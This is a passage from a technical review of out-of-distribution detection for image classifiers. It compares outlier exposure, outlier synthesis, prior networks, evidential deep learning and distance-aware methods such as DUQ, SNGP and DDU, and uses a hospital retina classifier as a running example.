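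Feature-space methods need no second dataset and don't generate images. The features of a trained classifier tend to form one cluster per class. Virtual outlier synthesis (VOS) fits a Gaussian distribution to each cluster, samples points from its low-probability regions and trains the network to give them high energy.

Li and Zhang (2025), in *Outlier Synthesis via Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, object that such points lack variety and sometimes fall inside a cluster. Their method, HamOS, starts from a point halfway between two neighbouring clusters. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampling procedure that uses equations from mechanics, gives the point a random push and moves it in small steps, favouring places far from both clusters. HamOS rejects moves that land too close to known classes. Each accepted position becomes an outlier, so a single walk yields points at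 various distances from the familiar data. Training then aims to make these points unlike any known class.

On CIFAR-10, with the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, HamOS missed 10.5% of foreign images. Softmax confidence from an ordinary network missed 32.2%, and VOS missed 42.4%, with a standard deviation of 21 points between runs. However, outliers are not the only difference between HamOS and the ordinary network, because HamOS also adds a loss that makes the clusters more compact and scores an input by its distance from training features instead of by softmax confidence.

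The fairest baseline is CIDER, which uses the same clustering loss without outliers. It missed 16.3% on CIFAR-10 and 49.6% on CIFAR-100, where HamOS missed 46.7%. The synthetic outliers therefore seem to account for about six points on CIFAR-10 and three on CIFAR-100. The test images were digits, house numbers, textures and scenes. *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* (2026) criticises such tests because most of the images are very unlike those in the task, which makes them less representative of practical use.

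Synthesizing outliers in feature space also depends on what the features already distinguish. If the network maps a photograph of an unfamiliar eye disease to the middle of a known class, training on outliers synthesized between the classes will not help detect it.

### Task images among the outliers

A dataset scraped from the web is likely to include the task's own classes. Hendrycks and colleagues removed the CIFAR images from their web photographs, but this leaves any other pictures of dogs and trucks. Training then rewards the model for giving "dog" a high probability when a picture of a dog is labelled, but for giving each of the ten classes 10% when it is unlabelled.

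Suppose dogs make up 10% of the task images and 1% of the outliers, and the network cannot tell the two groups of dogs apart. With a penalty weight of 0.5, the loss is smallest when the probability of "dog" is

$$\frac{0.10 + 0.5 \times 0.01/10}{0.10 + 0.5 \times 0.01} \approx 0.96.$$

If dogs also make up 10% of the outliers, this falls to 0.70. But if the two groups differ in sharpness, the network can reduce the loss further by being confident about one group and uncertain about the other. Contamination therefore increases how much the network can reduce the loss by using this shortcut.

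Semantically coherent OOD detection (SCOOD) is a benchmark for this situation. Its outlier set is Tiny ImageNet, including the images that show known classes. In testing, an image of a known class counts as familiar whichever dataset it comes from, so a network that has only learned to tell datasets apart does badly. Peng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection*, report that outlier exposure missed 50.5% of images of unknown classes on the CIFAR-10 version when the threshold accepted 95% of familiar images. Ordinary training without outliers missed 46.0%. The two figures come from separate comparisons and the training details may differ, but they show none of the large gain that outlier exposure gave in the original experiments.

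Peng and colleagues address the problem by sorting the outlier set during training. The network first trains on the labelled images for 30 epochs, then computes the energy of each unlabelled image. On CIFAR-10, an unlabelled image with lower energy than 90% of the labelled images counts as familiar and joins the class the network predicts for it. One with higher energy than 70% of the labelled images counts as an outlier. The network ignores the images in between and repeats the sorting in each epoch. A second full training run then uses the final selection.

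Combined with a loss that pulls images of the same class closer in feature space, this reduced the share of missed images to 13.1%, compared with 20.5% without the middle group. The result depends on the thresholds, though. When Peng and colleagues counted an image as familiar if its energy was lower than that of 60% of the labelled images, and as an outlier if it was higher than that of 90%, the network missed 85.3%. A developer with no labelled foreign images might not notice such a failure.

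*Taylor Outlier Exposure* (2024) proposes leaving the outlier set uncleaned and replacing the logarithm in the penalty with a polynomial. The polynomial stays finite even when the network assigns all its probability to one class, so a familiar image left among the outliers, such as a dog, should do less damage.

### The withdrawal of 80 Million Tiny Images

The early CIFAR results depend on a dataset that is no longer available. Its creators took more than 53,000 nouns from WordNet, a database of English words, and automatically downloaded images for each one, according to Silicon Republic's *80m images used to train AI pulled*. Abeba Birhane, a doctoral student in Dublin, found racist and misogynistic labels in the collection, according to Science Foundation Ireland's *Lero researcher finds racist and misogynistic terms in image library* (2020). MIT then took it offline and asked researchers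 to delete their copies, The Next Web (2020) reported. The creators explained that the collection was too large, and its images too small, to check reliably by hand.

Researchers who respect this request cannot repeat the original experiments exactly, but they can use the outlier sets from OpenOOD, a widely used benchmark for out-of-distribution detection. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection by Combining Existing Post-hoc Methods* (2024) lists these sets. OpenOOD uses TIN-597 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and for a task with 200 ImageNet classes it uses 800 other ImageNet classes.

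CIFAR-10 is a subset of 80 Million Tiny Images, so the old outliers had the same origin and resolution as the task images. Their replacement, TIN-597, comes from ImageNet, as does Tiny ImageNet, one of the benchmark's test sets for CIFAR. A network could therefore score well on that test by learning what shrunken ImageNet photographs look like, without recognising unfamiliar content. The ImageNet task avoids this particular mismatch because its outliers come from the same collection as the task images.

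### What a hospital could use

Large, varied outlier sets are not always available. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of sound recordings from faulty machines, which are scarce because faults are rare. Images of unusual eye diseases are scarce for the same reason. A hospital can more easily collect images of other body parts. *A knee cannot have lung disease* (2022) used X-rays of other body parts, along with ordinary photographs, as outliers for a chest X-ray classifier.

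For the retina classifier at hospital A, the main options are these:

| Outlier set | What the network could learn to flag | What remains uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| Web photographs | Files that are not medical images | Unfamiliar retinas |
| X-rays and scans of other organs | Misfiled medical images | Unfamiliar retinas |
| Retinas with diseases outside the task, photographed at hospital A | Those diseases and perhaps similar ones | Other diseases and new cameras |
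| Severely corrupted copies of hospital A's photographs | Unreadable images and some equipment faults | New diseases, and cameras that produce clear images with different colours |
| Synthetic points in feature space | Inputs that fall between the known classes | Inputs that the network places inside a known class |

The hospital can combine these sets. Retinas with other diseases are the most useful addition for unseen classes, but if they came from another clinic's camera, the network could learn to recognise the camera instead of the disease. Some of the patients may also have diabetic retinopathy, which would put task images among the outliers.

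None of the five sets contains photographs from hospital B's camera. Hospital A could ask for unlabelled ones and use them as outliers, but one of the network's two diagnoses would be correct for most of them, and the penalty would push the network towards 50/50 on photographs it might otherwise diagnose correctly.

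## Separating an ambiguous input from an unfamiliar one

After outlier exposure, the retina classifier may assign 50% to each label for both a borderline photograph and a misfiled chest X-ray, although only the photograph needs grading. In *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks*, Malinin and Gales (2018) proposed the *prior network*, a classifier that can tell such cases apart. It outputs a distribution over possible sets of class probabilities rather than a single set.

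### A distribution over class probabilities

The distribution is a Dirichlet distribution. For $K$ classes the network outputs $K$ positive numbers, $\alpha_1$ to $\alpha_K$, and these determine how plausible each candidate set of class probabilities $\mu = (\mu_1, \dots, \mu_K)$ is:

$$\mathrm{Dir}(\mu \mid \alpha) = \frac{\Gamma(\alpha_0)}{\prod_{c}\Gamma(\alpha_c)}\prod_{c=1}^{K}\mu_c^{\alpha_c-1}, \qquad \alpha_0 = \sum_{c=1}^{K}\alpha_c$$

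Here $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. The *mean* of the distribution gives class $c$ the probability $\alpha_c/\alpha_0$, which is the network's prediction. The sum $\alpha_0$ is the *precision*. The higher it is, the more tightly the candidates cluster around the mean.

The numbers can be read as counts. With three classes, every set of probabilities is equally plausible under (1, 1, 1), and each labelled example adds one to the number for its class. After 99 examples of class one the result is (100, 1, 1), a confident prediction. After 33 examples of each class it is (34, 34, 34), which means the three classes overlap here. An output of (1, 1, 1) means the network has no evidence about the class. The outputs (34, 34, 34) and (1, 1, 1) have the same mean, one third for each class, but their precisions are 102 and 3. The probability of any one class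 has a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points in (34, 34, 34), compared with 24 in (1, 1, 1).

An ordinary classifier already computes both the mean and the precision. If $\alpha_c = e^{z_c}$, where $z_c$ is the logit for class $c$, the mean is the softmax output and the precision $\alpha_0$ is the sum inside the energy score, so at a temperature of 1 the energy equals $-\ln \alpha_0$. But adding the same constant to every logit changes the precision without changing the softmax output, so a prior network needs a loss that sets the precision.

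### Splitting the total into two parts

Malinin and Gales measure total uncertainty by the entropy of the mean. They call the part that comes from overlapping classes *data uncertainty* and the part that comes from unfamiliar inputs *distributional uncertainty*. To find the data part, they take the entropy of each candidate set of probabilities and average over the Dirichlet distribution. The remainder is the distributional part, which is also the mutual information between the label $y$ and the probabilities $\mu$:

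$$\underbrace{I[y,\mu]}_{\text{distributional}} = \underbrace{H\big[\mathbb{E}[\mu]\big]}_{\text{total}} - \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[H[\mu]\big]}_{\text{data}}$$

The data part has the closed form $\sum_c \frac{\alpha_c}{\alpha_0}\big(\psi(\alpha_0+1)-\psi(\alpha_c+1)\big)$, where $\psi$ is the derivative of $\ln\Gamma$, so the split costs almost nothing to compute. For the three outputs it gives:

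| Output | Mean | Precision | Total | Data part | Distributional part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (100, 1, 1), confident | (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) | 102 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| (34, 34, 34), ambiguous | (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) | 102 | 1.10 | 1.09 | 0.01 |
| (1, 1, 1), unfamiliar | (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) | 3 | 1.10 | 0.83 | 0.27 |

The distributional part is low for both outputs with high precision and much higher for the unfamiliar input. The data part is still high for the unfamiliar input, because most sets of probabilities drawn at random are fairly even, which makes their average entropy high. A data part of 0.83 is therefore evidence of overlapping classes only if the precision is also high.

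Malinin and Gales also use the *differential entropy* of the Dirichlet distribution itself as a score. It is highest when the distribution is flat, as in (1, 1, 1).

### A sharp target and a flat target

Like outlier exposure, the training uses task data and an outlier set, but each target is now a Dirichlet distribution:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\text{in}}}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big[\mathrm{Dir}(\hat\alpha)\,\|\,\mathrm{Dir}(\alpha(x))\big]\Big] + \mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D_{\text{out}}}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big[\mathrm{Dir}(1,\dots,1)\,\|\,\mathrm{Dir}(\alpha(x'))\big]\Big]$$

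KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The target is flat for outliers, while for task images the target $\hat\alpha$ is sharp and puts nearly all its weight on the correct class. Developers choose its precision by hand, and Malinin and Gales used 100 for CIFAR-10 and 1,000 for handwritten digits (MNIST). They also gave each wrong class a small share of the mean, because a target with all its weight on one class is hard to optimise. On CIFAR-10 they added the ordinary classification loss.

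With CIFAR-100 as the outlier set, the CIFAR-10 network separated familiar images from Tiny ImageNet with an AUROC of 94.6%, compared with 88.7% for an ordinary network scored by entropy. On house numbers, the AUROCs were 98.5% and 90.8%. The network trained with outliers had a classification error of 8.5%, compared with 8.0% for the ordinary network.

The Dirichlet distribution contributed little to these gains. The entropy of the prior network's mean reached 94.3% on Tiny ImageNet, and using the rest of the distribution added only 0.3 points. Malinin and Gales explain that CIFAR-10 classes hardly overlap, which leaves few ambiguous images to confuse with unfamiliar ones. Softmax confidence was slightly better than any of the new scores at detecting the network's own mistakes.

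To create ambiguity, the researchers added strong random noise to handwritten digits, in both training and testing, and then tried to detect characters from other alphabets. The AUROC of the ordinary network's entropy fell from 98.8% to 58.4%, while that of the prior network's differential entropy stayed at 99.8%. This contrast is the paper's best evidence that a network can tell ambiguous inputs from unfamiliar ones. But the AUROC of the prior network's mutual information, which should isolate unfamiliarity, fell to 22.3%. This is far below the 50% expected by chance, so characters from other alphabets mostly scored lower than noisy digits.

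### Why the 2019 paper reversed the divergence

Malinin and Gales (2019), in *Reverse KL-Divergence Training of Prior Networks*, traced a fault to the direction of the divergence. KL divergence is not symmetric:

$$\mathrm{KL}[p\,\|\,q] = \int p(\mu)\,\ln\frac{p(\mu)}{q(\mu)}\,d\mu$$

The 2018 loss uses the *forward* direction, with the target as $p$ and the network's output as $q$. The integral becomes large if the output has almost no weight somewhere the target has weight, so the output must spread over everything the target covers.

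This causes trouble when classes overlap. Suppose the training data contain many nearly identical inputs, a third of them labelled as each class. Each input has a sharp target, (100, 1, 1), (1, 100, 1) or (1, 1, 100), so the average target is a mixture with a peak at each class. The best output would be (34, 34, 34), but a single Dirichlet distribution can cover all three peaks only if its parameters fall below one. Minimising the forward divergence gives about (0.22, 0.22, 0.22), which means that the input certainly belongs to one of the three classes, but each is equally likely. The distributional part of this output's uncertainty, measured by mutual information, is 0.66, more than twice the 0.27 of a flat output, so an ambiguous input scores higher than an unfamiliar one.

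The *reverse* divergence swaps the two distributions, so averaging over the labels is now equivalent to averaging the target numbers. Since the mean of 100, 1 and 1 is 34, the best output is (34, 34, 34), as intended.

Malinin and Gales confirmed this on artificial data with three overlapping classes. After forward training, mutual information was higher on the boundaries between classes than outside the data, and reverse training corrected this. The same fault probably explains the 22.3% in the earlier paper. Differential entropy would have avoided this fault because it is lower for (0.22, 0.22, 0.22) than for a flat output.

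On real images, the forward loss without the added classification loss raised the error on CIFAR-10 to 14.7%, compared with 8.0% for an ordinary network. The reverse loss gave 7.5%, and an ensemble of five gave 6.6%. The table shows AUROC with mutual information as the score. The outlier set was CIFAR-100 for the CIFAR-10 task and Tiny ImageNet for the CIFAR-100 task.

| Task and foreign images | Ensemble of five | Forward | Reverse |
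|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, house numbers | 89.5 | 97.8 | 98.2 |
| CIFAR-10, scenes | 93.2 | 91.6 | 95.7 |
| CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | 90.3 | 92.4 | 95.7 |
| CIFAR-100, house numbers | 78.9 | – | 84.8 |
| CIFAR-100, scenes | 85.6 | – | 100.0 |
| CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | 76.5 | – | 57.8 |

The last two rows belong to the same network. It flagged every scene photograph as unfamiliar but did little better than chance on CIFAR-10. Malinin and Gales attribute the poor CIFAR-10 result to the classifier's limited accuracy and an unsuitable outlier set. The network may also have relied on a shortcut, since CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images are similar in style and the scenes may share some property with Tiny ImageNet.

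Malinin and Gales also used the reverse loss to train on images that they had altered slightly to cause mistakes, with a target such as (2, 1, 1). The correct class still has the highest value, but the precision is only 4. This target teaches a network to give the right label and also signal that the image is unusual, which outlier exposure has no equivalent target for. In principle, labelled retina photographs from several cameras could get the target (2, 1) or (1, 2), depending on the diagnosis, but the 2019 experiments did not test a change of camera.

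### Evidential deep learning

A prior network needs an outlier set, which is hard to choose. Evidential deep learning (EDL), which Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir introduced in 2018, also outputs a Dirichlet distribution but usually trains on task data alone. The network produces a non-negative amount of *evidence* $e_k$ for each class, and $\alpha_k = e_k + 1$, so an input that yields no evidence gets the flat output (1, 1, 1). The uncertainty score is $K/\alpha_0$, called *vacuity* in the *probly* paper. It is 1 for (1, 1, 1) and 0.03 for both (34, 34, 34) and (100, 1, 1).

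Davies, Cerutti and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge from Uncertainty in Evidential Deep Learning*, give the loss for one example with correct label $y$ as

$$\ln\alpha_0 - \ln\alpha_y + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big[\mathrm{Dir}(\tilde\alpha)\,\|\,\mathrm{Dir}(1,\dots,1)\big],$$

where $\tilde\alpha$ is the output after setting the number for the correct class to 1. The first two terms reward a high probability for the correct class. The penalty applies only to evidence for wrong classes, and its weight $\lambda$ rises from near zero to its full value during training. If the output is (100, 1, 1) and class one is correct, there is no penalty. If class two is correct, all 99 units of evidence count against the network.

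This loss has no term for unfamiliar inputs, so the network can produce any amount of evidence for them. The method relies on unfamiliar images lacking the patterns that produce evidence.

The penalty also creates a problem with ambiguous inputs. When three labels are equally likely for an input, the first two terms average $\ln 3$ for both (34, 34, 34) and (1, 1, 1). The penalty is zero for (1, 1, 1) but about 3.9 for (34, 34, 34), because two thirds of its evidence is wrong whichever label applies. The loss is therefore lower for the output that means "unfamiliar", even though the input is only ambiguous.

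Davies and colleagues suspected this coupling and looked for it in trained networks. The total evidence from EDL depended strongly on the true class, which they attribute to some classes being easier to confuse than others. In text classification, the total alone was enough to identify the class about as accurately as the model's own predictions did. Prior networks, which were trained with outliers, showed the effect weakly or not at all.

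The strength of the coupling depends on the settings. A common version of EDL replaces the first two terms with a squared error, which is about 0.16 lower for (34, 34, 34) than for (1, 1, 1) because the candidates are less spread out. With $\lambda = 1$, the penalty of 3.9 outweighs this difference, so the total loss is still lower for (1, 1, 1). With $\lambda = 0.01$, the penalty shrinks to 0.04 and the total loss is lower for (34, 34, 34). The *probly* library uses a final weight of 1.0 on CIFAR-10 and 0.01 on ImageNet, so two models both called EDL may treat ambiguous inputs quite differently.

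### Two critiques from 2024

The usual argument for separating the two kinds of uncertainty is that they call for different remedies. More training data cannot resolve a true overlap between classes, but it should reduce uncertainty that comes from ignorance. Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024) show in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* that the learned uncertainty does not shrink with more training data.

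They first prove that the reverse prior network and several evidential methods minimise versions of the same objective. They then work out the best possible output on task data. If $\eta(x)$ stands for the true class probabilities of input $x$, the methods based on the reverse divergence aim for

$$\mathrm{Dir}\big((1,\dots,1) + \nu\,\eta(x)\big),$$

where $\nu$ is a number that the developer sets, equal to $1/\lambda$ in the evidential methods. With $\nu = 99$, an input that is evenly split between three classes has the target (34, 34, 34). The size of the training set appears nowhere in the formula, so the target is the same after a thousand examples as after a million. The counts in a Dirichlet output are not counts of anything the network has seen. Shen and colleagues also trained networks on datasets of different sizes. Accuracy improved with more data, while mutual information on test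 images remained almost constant.

The data part is no more reliable. It should be zero for an input whose label is certain, but with three classes, the target gives that same input 0.10 if $\nu$ is 99 and 0.50 if $\nu$ is 9.

Shen and colleagues conclude that these methods work as detectors of unfamiliar inputs, much like energy training, because high precision is equivalent to low energy. The best energy margin for familiar CIFAR-10 images, −23, corresponds to a precision of about ten billion, whereas the 2018 prior network was trained toward a precision of 100. In tests on CIFAR-10, detection improved as $\lambda$ decreased and the target precision grew, which makes precision hard to interpret as a measure of ignorance.

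According to Shen and colleagues, the problem arises because a network with one fixed set of weights doesn't account for *model uncertainty*, the doubt about which weights are right. They therefore train several networks on random subsets of the data, then train a single network to reproduce the spread of their predictions. This network was better than most of the alternatives at detecting unfamiliar inputs, especially on CIFAR-100, and its uncertainty shrank with more data. Training takes more computation, but the final model is still deterministic and needs only one pass.

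In *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024) propose comparing a model's Dirichlet output with a *reference distribution*. This is the distribution of predictions for one input that would result from drawing many new training sets of the same size and training an ordinary classifier on each. Its spread shows how much the prediction depends on which data the developers happened to collect, and the Dirichlet output should match that spread.

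They prove that it generally does not. Without a penalty, one of the best solutions for the kind of loss used in most evidential classifiers concentrates entirely on a single set of probabilities, and so reports no ignorance at all. A penalty prevents this collapse, but the penalty's weight fixes an "uncertainty budget" for the whole training set, regardless of the true amount of ignorance. The theorem about penalties guarantees only that the two distributions differ for some weight and some input.

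The experiments show the mismatch is common in practice, at least on a small problem. Jürgens and colleagues generated data with one input feature and two classes, so they could draw 100 fresh training sets and compute the reference. They trained evidential models on 100, 500 and 1,000 examples. The models' ranges differed clearly from the reference, most of all where there were no training data. Changing the penalty weight over several orders of magnitude didn't fix this. They could not run the same check on retinal photographs, because nobody can draw unlimited new training sets from the true source.

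### When a ranking is enough

Both teams accept that the methods can still be useful for detection. Jürgens and colleagues point out that a detector needs only relative uncertainty, with foreign inputs scoring higher than familiar ones. AUROC depends only on this ranking. Doubling every score and the threshold would change neither the ranking nor the alarms. Shen and colleagues say that practitioners can use EDL to detect foreign data if they know its limits.

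This defence covers the alarm at hospital B but not every use the split seemed to offer. Staff couldn't use the distributional part to decide whether collecting another thousand photographs would help, or compare its value between two networks trained with different settings. The concession also doesn't show that the ranking is correct for any particular kind of foreign input, because only tests can establish that.

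More recent work mostly accepts the critiques. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026), which applies evidential learning to clicks on ranked results, treats the method as a heuristic and uses an entropy term and early stopping to keep the distribution from collapsing. *Possibilistic Predictive Uncertainty for Deep Learning* (2026) agrees that such methods lack principled foundations and derives a new training objective from possibility theory, a framework for reasoning with insufficient knowledge. *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (2025) identifies a practical fault. When a network produces zero evidence, the gradient vanishes, so training cannot correct the examples the network has failed to learn.

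Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026) give the fullest defence of EDL in *Generalized Evidential Deep Learning*. They derive it from a generalised form of Bayesian inference in which the evidence acts as pseudo-counts that the network predicts for each input. On this view, the score represents distributional uncertainty with the weights held fixed. They agree that the score doesn't vanish with more data, but argue that it never measured uncertainty about the weights. This answers the charge of incoherence more than the practical complaint, since users still can't tell from the score whether more data would help.

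They support the interpretation by showing that the score rises and falls with mutual information. When the precision $\alpha_0$ is high, mutual information is approximately $(K-1)/(2\alpha_0)$. The score is also close to a constant divided by the precision, so the agreement largely follows from the formulas. The score also rose as they applied stronger snow, brightness, pixelation and noise effects to CIFAR-10 images, which is more informative.

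Their revised method also applies the penalty to all the evidence instead of only the misleading part. When a CIFAR-10 classifier was tested on detecting house numbers, the revised method reached an AUPR of 92.6%, compared with 79.1% for the original EDL, with familiar images as the positive class. Against CIFAR-100, the revised method scored 85.4% and the original 84.2%, but an earlier variant scored 87.7%. The revised method's results varied by 5 to 6 points between runs.

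It is unclear whether training on an outlier set improves a Dirichlet model. Liu, Gao and colleagues report much worse results for prior networks than for EDL, but their prior networks were probably badly trained. Their CIFAR-10 accuracy was 27% for the forward version and 65% for the reverse one, whereas Malinin and Gales had obtained 85% and 92.5%. Shen and colleagues ran the methods themselves and found no clear advantage for the reverse prior network over evidential models trained without outliers. They also found that methods trained on outliers are sensitive to the choice of network architecture, which may have hidden a benefit.

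## Measuring distance from the training data instead of using a second dataset

Distance-based methods avoid the problem of choosing a second dataset by training on the task data alone. They give a new input a higher uncertainty score the further it lies from the training data.

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, derive what such a classifier should report. They assume that foreign inputs may have the worst possible labels and measure the loss by the Brier score, the squared error of the probabilities. If $q(x)$ is the probability that input $x$ is familiar, the best prediction is

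$$p(y \mid x) = q(x)\,p_{\text{in}}(y \mid x) + (1-q(x))\,\frac{1}{K},$$

where $p_{\text{in}}$ is the prediction learned from the task data and $K$ is the number of classes. An input that is certainly foreign should get the uniform output, which is also the target in outlier exposure. The difficulty is estimating $q(x)$. An ordinary classifier gives little help, because its confidence depends on how far an input lies from the boundaries between classes, whether or not any training data lie nearby.

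### Feature collapse

Distances between raw pixels don't reliably reflect what images show, so these methods measure distance between features. But a network may give an unfamiliar image the same features as a familiar one, which is called *feature collapse*. No score computed from the features can then tell the two images apart.

*Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network*, the paper that introduced DUQ, illustrates the cause with two measurements. Both usually lie within a few units of zero, and the label depends only on whether the first is positive. The best classifier therefore ignores the second and treats (1, 1000) just like (1, 0). The labels alone don't show whether it should. A value of 1,000 should raise an alarm if the second measurement is a medical value, but the classifier is right to ignore it if it is the temperature on a distant planet.

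To prevent collapse, the methods try to keep distances between features roughly in line with distances between inputs:

$$L_1\, d(x_1,x_2) \;\le\; \lVert h(x_1)-h(x_2)\rVert \;\le\; L_2\, d(x_1,x_2)$$

Here $h(x)$ is the features of input $x$, $d$ is a distance between inputs, and $L_1$ and $L_2$ are positive constants. The lower bound keeps the features of different inputs apart. The upper bound prevents a tiny change in the input from causing a large change in the features, which would make the classifier generalise poorly. The constraint can reduce accuracy because the network must keep differences that are irrelevant to the labels.

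### DUQ: distance to a class centre

DUQ replaces the softmax layer with one centre $e_c$ per class and computes a kernel value for each:

$$K_c(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{\tfrac{1}{n}\lVert W_c h(x)-e_c\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

$W_c$ is a learned matrix for the class, $n$ is the number of coordinates of the centre, and the length scale $\sigma$ sets how quickly the value falls with distance. The network predicts the class with the largest $K_c$, and a small maximum means high uncertainty. The values don't have to add up to one, so they can all be close to zero when no class fits.

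Van Amersfoort and colleagues found that $\sigma = 0.1$ gave the best accuracy on CIFAR-10. With this setting, the kernel value is $e^{-r^2/0.02}$, where $r$ is the root-mean-square distance to a centre. The table shows kernel values for four invented inputs to the retina classifier.

| Input | Distances to the two centres | Kernel values |
|---|---|---|
| Clear photograph from hospital A | 0.05 and 0.25 | 0.88 and 0.04 |
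| Borderline photograph from hospital A | 0.15 and 0.15 | 0.32 and 0.32 |
| Chest X-ray with distinct features | 0.30 and 0.40 | 0.01 and below 0.001 |
| Chest X-ray after feature collapse | 0.05 and 0.25 | 0.88 and 0.04 |

A threshold of 0.4 flags the X-ray with distinct features but misses the collapsed one. It also flags the borderline photograph, so DUQ can confuse ambiguous inputs with unfamiliar ones. Van Amersfoort and colleagues note that training can reduce this problem by moving the centres of overlapping classes closer together, but they acknowledge that DUQ has no formal way to separate the two kinds of uncertainty.

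Training pulls each image towards the centre of its own class and away from the others. The centres are running averages of the training features. Nothing in this procedure controls where foreign images end up, so DUQ adds a gradient penalty:

$$\lambda\left[\Big\lVert \nabla_x \sum_c K_c(x)\Big\rVert^2 - 1\right]^2$$

The gradient measures how fast the sum of the kernel values changes as the pixels change. If the network has collapsed around an image, the gradient is zero and the penalty is $\lambda$. A one-sided penalty, which applies only when the gradient is too large, would be zero there and would allow the collapse. In a test with two crescent-shaped classes in a plane, DUQ needed the two-sided penalty to be uncertain everywhere away from the data.

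Van Amersfoort and colleagues call their explanation of the penalty speculative. The gradient at an image points in a single direction, and the penalty has no effect on changes at right angles to it. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, which leaves 3,071 such directions, so collapse is still mathematically possible.

The penalty nevertheless raised the AUROC for detecting house numbers from 86.1% to 92.7% when DUQ was trained on CIFAR-10, while accuracy fell from 94.2% to 93.2%. An ordinary network reached an AUROC of 90.6%, so DUQ did better only with the penalty. On a classifier of clothing images tested against handwritten digits, a penalty weight of 0.05 raised the AUROC from 94.8% to 95.5%, but a weight of 1 lowered it to 93.4%. For CIFAR-10, the team chose the weight by checking how well the score identified the network's mistakes on held-out task data, which required no foreign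 images.

### SNGP: a Gaussian process as the last layer

The spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process (SNGP) constrains the weights instead of the gradient. The *spectral norm* of a weight matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector, and spectral normalisation rescales the matrix during training to limit this factor. The method relies on residual layers, which add their input to their output, so that $x$ becomes $x+g(x)$. If $g$ stretches differences by a factor of at most $c<1$, then

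$$(1-c)\lVert x_1-x_2\rVert \le \lVert x_1+g(x_1)-x_2-g(x_2)\rVert \le (1+c)\lVert x_1-x_2\rVert.$$

With $c=0.5$, one layer preserves at least half of any distance. Ten such layers are guaranteed to preserve only about a thousandth of it and can stretch it up to 58-fold, so the guarantee becomes loose in a deep network.

SNGP then replaces the last layer with an approximate Gaussian process. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions that gives every new input a predicted value and a variance. With the kernel $e^{-\lVert h-h'\rVert^2/2}$ and a single noise-free training example, the variance at distance $d$ from that example is $1-e^{-d^2}$. It is 0.22 at a distance of 0.5, 0.63 at 1 and 0.98 at 2.

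An exact calculation would be too expensive for a large training set. SNGP therefore passes the features through a layer with fixed random weights $W$ and offsets $b$:

$$\Phi(h)=\sqrt{2/D}\,\cos(-Wh+b), \qquad z_k=\Phi(h)^\top\beta_k$$

$D$ is the number of random features, and training learns only the output weights $\beta_k$ in this last part of the network. The variance of logit $z_k$ is approximately

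$$\Phi(h)^\top\Big(I+\sum_i p_{i,k}(1-p_{i,k})\,\Phi_i\Phi_i^\top\Big)^{-1}\Phi(h),$$

where the sum runs over the training examples and $p_{i,k}$ is the probability that the network gives example $i$ for class $k$. Each example lowers the variance of inputs with similar features. When the variance is high, SNGP shrinks the logits, which moves the probabilities towards uniform. The entropy of these probabilities can then serve as the uncertainty score. Everything still happens in a single pass.

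### DDU: density in feature space

Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, asked whether DUQ and SNGP need their special output layers at all. Their method, DDU, trains an ordinary softmax classifier with residual layers and spectral normalisation. After training, it fits a Gaussian distribution to the features $z$ of each class by computing their mean $\mu_c$ and covariance $\Sigma_c$. The density of a new input's features is

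$$q(z)=\sum_c \pi_c\,\mathcal{N}(z;\mu_c,\Sigma_c),$$

where $\pi_c$ is the share of training examples in class $c$. Low density marks an input as unfamiliar, and high softmax entropy marks a familiar input as ambiguous. A borderline retina photograph should have high density and high entropy. A misfiled X-ray should have low density, whatever its entropy.

To test this separation, the team trained classifiers on handwritten digits, including deliberately ambiguous ones, and used pictures of clothing as unfamiliar inputs. Softmax entropy identified the ambiguous digits but took almost any value on clothing. Feature density separated clothing from digits in a residual network with spectral normalisation, but the densities overlapped in two older designs without these constraints. Feature density also rose as the training set grew, whereas softmax entropy hardly changed. The evidential score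 does not rise with the size of the training set in this way.

The table gives average AUROCs over 25 runs for networks trained on CIFAR-10.

| Method | House numbers | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 94.4 | 89.4 | 88.4 |
| DUQ | 93.7 | 85.9 | 86.8 |
| SNGP | 94.0 | 91.1 | 90.0 |
| DDU | 97.9 | 91.3 | 91.1 |
| Ensemble of five | 97.7 | 92.1 | 90.1 |

DDU matched the ensemble with much less computation. DUQ did worse than plain softmax entropy on all three test sets, which contradicts the result for house numbers in the DUQ paper.

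### What the methods cost

In the DUQ paper, one epoch of training took 103 seconds for DUQ, 21 for an ordinary network and 105 for an ensemble of five. DUQ trains more slowly than an ordinary network because its penalty requires differentiating a gradient. Once trained, it was about 25% slower to run. Postels, Segu and colleagues (2022) timed the methods on the same hardware and network design in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*. The times below are in milliseconds per CIFAR-10 image.

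| Method | What it constrains | Uncertainty score | Training | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | Nothing | Softmax entropy | 1.14 | 0.36 |
| DUQ | Gradient of the kernel values | Distance to the nearest centre | 3.68 | 0.35 |
| SNGP | Spectral norm of the weights | Entropy after shrinking the logits | 2.47 | 0.44 |
| DDU | Spectral norm of the weights | Feature density | 2.26 | 0.49 |

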